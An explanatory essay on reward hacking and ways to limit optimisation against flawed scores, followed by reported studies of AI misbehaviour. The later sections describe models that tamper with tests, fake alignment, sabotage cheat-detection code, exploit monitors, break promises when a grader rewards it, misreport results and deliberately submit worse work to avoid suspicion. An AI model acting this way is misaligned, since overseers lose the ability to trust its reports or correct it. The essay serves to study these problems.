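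Maximizing the sum may also sacrifice the true values to the other candidates. Demski points out that a candidate needs more than half the total weight to be guaranteed any influence on the choice. None of the views in Armstrong's example has that much. A future rated 0 under the total view and 1 under the other two has a weighted sum of 0.55, higher than the 0.45 for a future with the opposite ratings.

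Giving goals equal weight doesn't push a system to compromise either. Demski's example is a machine that gives 50 per cent weight to making paperclips and 50 per cent to making staples. If an object that serves as both is less efficient to make, the machine scores higher by making only one of them. A compromise worth 0.45 on each goal scores 0.45 overall, while complete success on one and failure on the other scores 0.5.

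Armstrong replies that this depends on value rising in proportion to resources. If an outcome loses almost all its value to people when any key variable is lost, designers can build that into the score, as the soft minimum does. The soft minimum would score the compromise at 0.45 and the one-sided result close to zero.

The true values may also be missing from the mixture, in which case no way of combining the candidates will protect them. Armstrong accepts this, but proposes to define people's values as whatever a specified process of construction produces. The right answer would then be in the mixture by definition, provided the set of candidates was enormous. The system also wouldn't need to foresee every future problem, only to recognise each one when it arose. Demski doubts that people have exact values for such a process to find, and would prefer methods that work without the right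 answer among the candidates. Candidates learned from the same data should overlap, though, which makes it harder to satisfy some while ruining others. Demski and Armstrong agree that the extra information reduces the problem, but not that it solves it.

The computer scientist Wei Dai has a different worry, that permanent fuzziness could waste most of what is possible because a system would keep spending resources on values that people might have had but don't. In Armstrong's model, equal spending puts 90 per cent of the budget into 900 variables that nobody cares about. An agent that knew the right 105 could raise each of them to 3.1 instead of 1.0. If returns did not diminish, the difference would be more than ninefold.

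Armstrong would accept a known loss to avoid the probable disaster of maximising a precise but wrong goal, and thinks the loss is tolerable because human values have diminishing returns. Dai also fears that such a system would obstruct people who tried to clarify their own values, because their goals would then diverge from the system's. On that view, safety depends mainly on being able to shut the system down, and fuzziness contributes little.

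### Penalties for changing behaviour

The most common restraint leaves the score alone and penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Distance matters because, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes, strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

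How much protection this gives depends on λ. The best policy under the penalty can make a plan at most e^(d/λ) times as likely as it was at the start, where d is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. For the earlier plans F, G and H, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, d is 0.22, so the limit is about 81 times when λ is 0.05 and more than 10¹⁹ times when λ is 0.005. The second limit is too high to offer any protection.

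Engineers usually set λ by trial and error, and without a gold score they can't tell which value is best. The penalty also discourages new plans whether they are brilliant or disastrous, so a strong penalty keeps the policy from improving much on its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

### Stopping training early

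Another option is to stop training before true value falls, but the training reward doesn't show when that will happen. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to derive a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. A policy's total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which that reward increases. The proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are separated by an angle.

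At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as never opening a certain gate, and training has to turn and follow it. Each turn slows the proxy's rise and may send the policy in a direction that lowers the true reward.

Suppose the designers are sure that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If training is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward cannot fall while this sum is 90 degrees or less, which is the same as saying that cos φ is at least sin θ. Training should therefore stop when

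proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × the highest possible gain.

Training stops when the proxy's rate of increase falls below half its maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or below 17 per cent of its maximum if θ is 10 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without the rule, but never fell from its peak when the rule was used. However, the rule reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops optimisation as soon as any reward within the angle θ might start to fall, even though the true one would usually have kept rising.

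The researchers knew both rewards, so they could calculate the angle. The city would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of plans. An estimate that was too high would only make the policy lose more benefit, but with one that was too low, the guarantee would no longer hold, and in the worst case true value could fall as far as it would have without the rule. The city would also need to estimate how often its policy takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of work and is imprecise in a large problem.

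### Choosing at random among good plans

A *quantiliser* limits optimisation without needing an estimate of how wrong the score is. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarised the idea in *New paper* (2015). The system starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

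No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm therefore cannot exceed 1/q times the base's expected harm, even if the score ranks the most harmful actions highest. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans the city's engineers would propose floods 1,000 homes, and that the reward model completely overlooks this harm:

| Plans the system chooses from | Highest possible chance of the disaster | Highest possible expected harm |
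|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 0.1 homes |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1 home |
| Top 1% | 1% | 10 homes |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 1,000 homes |

For plans F, G and H, picking from the top half gives an average true value of 0.88, better than the KL penalty achieves with any λ. Picking from the top 10 per cent gives 0.78, and picking from the top 1 per cent always selects plan H, whose true value is 0.30. So the designers' choice of q matters as much here as their choice of λ does for the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a system could adjust q for itself.

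The guarantee applies to each choice separately. If the barrier system picked from the top 10 per cent of actions every hour for a day, a particular sequence of 24 actions could become 10²⁴ times as likely as before. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The city could quantilise whole plans for a storm instead, but then each plan would have to include responses to possible changes in the forecast.

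*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error. It holds when the score may overlook serious harms but not unlimited benefits. Otherwise, the base distribution can look harmless on average because hidden benefits offset hidden harms. If half the engineers' plans have a hidden benefit of 10 and half a hidden harm of 10, the average is zero, but the top tenth by score could all be harmful. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

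Carey also trained quantilisers on people's play in three games with faulty scores. In Video Pinball, a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, the quantilisers did better on the true objective than a system trained to maximise the faulty score. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, picking from the top 1 per cent of demonstrations also did substantially better than plain imitation. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the theory gave them a guarantee. This may be because a trained network only approximates the distribution it should be sampling from.

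In a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a contributor says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. Best-of-n selection is a practical substitute because it chooses only among the n plans the system draws, which makes any given plan at most n times as likely. Generating ten plans with a policy that imitates the engineers and keeping the best would therefore have the same tenfold limit as picking from the top 10 per cent.

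The guarantee also makes a quantiliser less useful. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a model that is very unlikely to take over the world is also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry problems, because both are improbable under the base distribution. For the barriers, that may be acceptable in ordinary storms. But in a storm worse than any the engineers have handled, their usual plans might all be bad, and a quantiliser would mostly choose among them.

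### Treating the score as evidence

All of these methods restrain a policy without identifying where its score is likely to be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) estimates this from the conditions under which designers wrote the reward. Designers test a reward in certain situations and keep it if it produces good behaviour there, but those tests don't show whether it will do so in situations they never considered.

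The method considers many candidates for the true reward. For each one, it calculates how likely the designers would have been to choose the reward they did:

P(chosen reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V).

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the chosen reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designers are at choosing a reward. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate. Two candidates that would favour the same behaviour in training are about equally likely, even if they differ in every other way.

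Suppose the city designed its reward using storms that never reached the chemical store. Weights of −100, 0 and +100 on flooding the store would then fit the evidence equally well. In a new storm, one plan loses 3 points, while another loses only 1 but floods the store. If the system averages the candidate weights, flooding the store has a weight of zero, so it would choose the second plan. If it plans for the worst candidate, the second plan scores −101, so it would choose the first.

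Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but forgets that lava exists. A robot that followed the reward literally often drove through lava, while one that planned for the worst case among the candidate rewards reliably avoided it in the simplest tests. The cautious robot also avoided lava when it had no lava detector and had to use 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had to work from squares that were already classified, which made it harder to tell where the reward was uncertain.

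This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including, in the paper's example, "a giant pot of gold". Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If designers set the value of the present state to zero under every candidate reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates vary widely. In the paper's tests, typical behaviour from training worked better as the reference. Designers therefore limit how hard the robot pursues reward through both their choice of reference point and their list of candidates. If no candidate resembles the true reward, the method can't reliably find a good plan.

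### Training against the worst plausible score

A more recent method also optimises for the worst case, but designers need to specify only one number, which describes how far they trust the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the city's current procedures. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward with that correlation.

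For any policy, they can calculate the worst case exactly. With the proxy rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the new policy's guaranteed improvement is

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where m is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference. For a policy that always makes one choice, χ² is 1/p − 1, where p is the reference policy's probability of making that choice.

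Plans F and H show how strongly this favours familiar behaviour. They started with probabilities of 49 and 2 per cent, and the proxy's correlation with true value was 0.82. The figures, in standard deviations of true value, are:

| Policy | m | χ² | Guaranteed improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always F | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Always H | 1.40 | 49 | −2.8 | −2.7 |

H scores higher than F on the proxy, but F does much better in the worst-case calculation. H would do better in that calculation only if the designers believed the correlation was above about 0.998.

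Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and tomato watering, and on a chatbot. Its worst-case results consistently beat those of an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference but trusts the given proxy. This is partly expected, since the new method trains directly for the worst case. On the actual true reward, it was only competitive with the earlier method. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, and the new policies generally had higher and steadier average results. In the chatbot test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case result than the new method.

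A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. This makes the worst case less extreme and shows which features a policy neglects. But this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features that nobody had listed.

There is no principled way to choose the correlation r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The choice has a large effect because the penalty's weight relative to the proxy is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 3.2 when r is 0.3 and 0.48 when r is 0.9. The correlation also doesn't constrain the reward for actions that the reference policy never takes, so the worst-case reward for them can be arbitrarily bad. In theory, the policy should therefore never take such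 actions, but in practice the estimates were sometimes too rough to prevent this.

### Asking a person or waiting

When candidate scores conflict, a system can ask a person instead of assuming the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be essential, since the system could learn from an answer whether an unfamiliar object is lava or gold. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea with a system that asks the designer to choose among several reward functions based on the behaviour they produce. The system picks the questions it expects to be most informative.

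*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions about several environments with a planner that avoids actions whose value is uncertain. In its grid worlds, the planner came close to the best possible behaviour after about 30 updates. Until then, it earned less reward than an ordinary planner. A program with access to the true reward answered the questions, so the tests don't show how well people would answer them.

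For the barriers, the value of asking an operator first depends on how many homes would be lost because of the delay. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of saving ten homes and a 10 per cent chance of flooding 50. Acting at once saves a net four homes on average. If the operator can tell whether the plan would save homes or flood them, asking is better as long as the delay means losing fewer than about 5.6 of the ten homes. Asking an operator who knows no more than the system would only add the delay.

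Doing nothing is not a safe default for flood gates, so a better fallback is the plan the engineers would follow without the system. The city could let the policy depart from that plan only when the change improves every candidate score, or it could accept small losses on one score for large gains on the others. The strict rule would reject many good plans, and the looser one would sometimes harm people whose interests only one score represents. If the scores conflict because neither plan is better, asking even a well-informed operator will not reveal a right answer.

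## Checking what the trained model pursues

Quantilisers, penalties and early stopping limit how far a policy moves towards a high score, but they don't determine what the policy has learned to pursue. The city could simulate storms in which water comes in from the east to expose a policy that merely keeps the central gauge low. But a policy that works out what the evaluators are measuring would pass this test by protecting the eastern district whenever it expected someone to check there.

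### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Writers at MIRI had long said that it would be extremely hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes as people would. In the 2023 forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this part of the alignment problem was largely solved, or at least much easier than MIRI had expected, because anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and usually get a judgement that an ordinary person would accept.

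Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they expected a powerful AI system to understand people and not care, and that they had never expected it to misunderstand them. A system needs a good model of human values just to predict what people will write. That model may have no influence on what the system itself tries to achieve, just as a con artist can know what a victim values without caring about it.

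Barnett had anticipated this reply. He claimed only that people now had a function they could consult, and he left open whether an AI system would act on it. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much of the original difficulty was in obtaining such a function.

GPT-4o's high score on everyday morality supports Barnett's claim for everyday cases. The claim is weaker for difficult judgements, such as those about the research proposals in *TASTE*. It is also weaker for scores under strong optimisation, as the sycophantic GPT-4o and the policies trained on rubrics showed, so a judge that is good enough to consult can still be too unreliable to train on.

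Supporting MIRI's reply requires a different kind of evidence, a model that knows what people want but does something else. Experiments since 2025 have produced several such models.

### When cheating spreads

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published one of these experiments in November 2025. They further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that the testing software treats as success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks they knew were open to such tricks.

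The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. But its scores also got worse on all six of their tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, starting around when successful cheating passed 2 per cent of attempts. The model did two things nobody had trained it to do. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

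Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. An audit that resembled the safety training would therefore have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. A third remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training say that cheating is acceptable. The model then cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat breaks that association.

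The experiment shows that such spreading can happen but doesn't measure how often it does, because the researchers taught the model about the tricks and picked tasks where they worked. In a smaller experiment, described in the forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on cheats that did little harm raised the rate of cheating from 28 to 78 per cent in cases where cheating required serious harm and evading oversight.

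Good behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with an open 20-billion-parameter model. The trained model was also harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their training data weren't good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

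### Penalising the cheating

If cheating in training can spread, the obvious precaution is to catch and penalise it. *Steering RL Training* tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model that solved programming problems. The model could write its own version of the function that checked its answers. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09 per cent of answers. After 200 steps of training, 79 per cent of its answers passed only because they replaced the function, and another 14 per cent were correct but replaced it anyway.

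With a perfect monitor, penalizing every cheating answer reduced cheating to about zero. Removing those answers from the training data instead left cheating at 0.9 per cent, and in some runs it slowly increased. Correct answers that also replaced the function still earned rewards, so the model kept replacing it.

Real monitors make mistakes, and a short calculation shows how these change the incentive. The penalty in the experiment equalled the reward for a correct answer, which can be set to 1. Suppose the monitor gives the wrong verdict on a share e of all answers, at random. A cheating answer always collects the reward but usually incurs the penalty, so it earns 1 − (1 − e) = e on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns s − e, because the monitor sometimes penalises it by mistake. Cheating therefore pays better whenever

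s < 2e.

With a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time, cheating is the better strategy on problems where honest attempts succeed less than 20 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent accuracy, that threshold rises to 60 per cent. This is another reason for the city to give severe storms special attention.

The experiment roughly fits this picture. With the 90 per cent monitor and a penalty, one of the three training runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15 per cent. But a monitor that read the model's internal activity prevented all cheating, although it was only about 80 per cent accurate during training. Its errors were presumably not random, and it may have detected early signs of cheating. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in their monitors, which raises e during training, so the penalty loses its effect. Inoculation prompting gave only modest and unreliable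 protection, though this experiment measured the cheating itself and not its spread to other behaviour.

### Siding with the grader

A policy trained with penalties for cheating may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to avoid only the cheating that the grader detects. *Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward instead of on what users or developers want. It is hard to detect because it produces the same behaviour as the intended motive whenever the grader rewards what people intended. More training on such cases doesn't help, since a reward-seeking policy that correctly predicts the grader already earns full reward.

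Reading a model's written reasoning reveals some cases, but models can act on such beliefs without writing them down. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is not enough either, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer it expects the testers to like. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing an invented world, and trained models on them. The documents reported only what various authorities preferred, never how an AI system behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

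An early version of the method failed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain programming style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law. A model that served users could likewise adopt a grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it.

To rule this out, the researchers gave each model two authorities that wanted opposite things. One copy learned that the grader wanted single quotation marks in code and the users wanted double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

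R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't),

where R is how often the model shows the behaviour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. The researchers usually compared odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

They first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

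They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run for capability that included no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with the users, the leadership or European law. The versions differed much less in conflicts between two of the other authorities. This suggests that training had made the model more responsive to graders, not to authority in general. The increase in following the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

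Quotation marks do no harm, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
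|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In one case the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, made the promise and broke it. The model could state what its developers wanted but did something else, which is the kind of evidence that MIRI's reply to Barnett needed. A second test, in which the model had the chance to falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

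The method also identified two open models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, that had learned to cheat by tampering with their tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models seem to have developed a broader tendency to favour the grader along with the cheating.

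All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the o3 versions were not the ones OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may not have made Olmo more reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their method work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could simply mean that the documents or the training were unsuitable.

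The city could adapt the method if its barrier policy were a language model. It would teach one copy that inspectors grade the central gauge while residents care about the eastern homes, and teach another copy the reverse. If the two copies then chose different gate settings in the same storm, each favoring what it had been taught inspectors grade, the city would know that the policy's good record depended on what it expected inspectors to check.

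### Why varied training might make it worse

Engineers usually vary the training tasks so that a policy doesn't learn a narrow habit such as watching one gauge, but this variety may favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward.

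Suppose 10,000 rounds of training are split evenly among ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced in 1,000 rounds. If there are 1,000 kinds, it is reinforced in only ten. Working out what the grader will reward can help in all 10,000 rounds, however many kinds of task there are, and so can sincerely trying to do what people want, provided the graders reward it. Variety therefore discourages narrow habits but doesn't determine which general strategy replaces them.

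*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Even when reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety in training can make it dominant. The rarer it is at first, the more variety is needed, following roughly a power law. These results come from simplified mathematics, and real training may differ, as the failure to find the effect in Olmo suggests.

### Two explanations for less cheating

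If reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking, we might expect the newest models to cheat more. This seemed to be happening in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents also hacked the AI company Hugging Face that month during a cybersecurity test, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

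Measurements from late 2026 look much better for some developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models for safety, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one failure, in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Some of the rates, including four reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), are:

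| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range is so wide that developers' choices must matter a great deal, and training capable models clearly does not have to make them cheat at high rates. However, the models with low rates may have become more inclined to do what people intend, or they may have become better at recognising tests and avoiding cheating that testers can see. A model that cheats in 20 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, would cheat in 2 per cent of tests. A model that cheats in 2 per cent of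 all tasks would have the same test result.

There is some evidence for the second explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a task that tempts models to take a shortcut. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence reduced the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and a well-meaning agent might have read the sentence as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome.

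Cheating can also become harder to see. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments. The few cases the grader flagged looked at first like the grader's mistakes, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of about 30 per cent in the same tests and 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's, so a single rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues mention a more deliberate case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a worse solution than it could have because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

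Tests that resemble real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. This favours the first explanation, but OpenAI lists models' awareness that they are being tested as a limitation of its results.

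Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of attention to a grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the representation affected what the model did, which a correlation alone could not show.

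### What an outside reviewer could conclude

Developers have an interest in the first explanation, so an independent opinion is valuable. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

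METR could not establish what the models were pursuing. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A conclusion based on a model's limited capability also has to be checked again for each more capable model, even if the model's aims have not changed.

The city could limit its policy in the same way, by letting it control a few gates within a range that engineers have checked and by letting a person override it. The city would then depend less on knowing what the policy pursues. A system that protected humanity in general would need far wider powers, so this reason for confidence would not apply.

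METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside inspectors of the flood barriers would likewise need the policy's full records, including failed tests and rejected plans, because a summary by the system's builders could leave out the most important cases.
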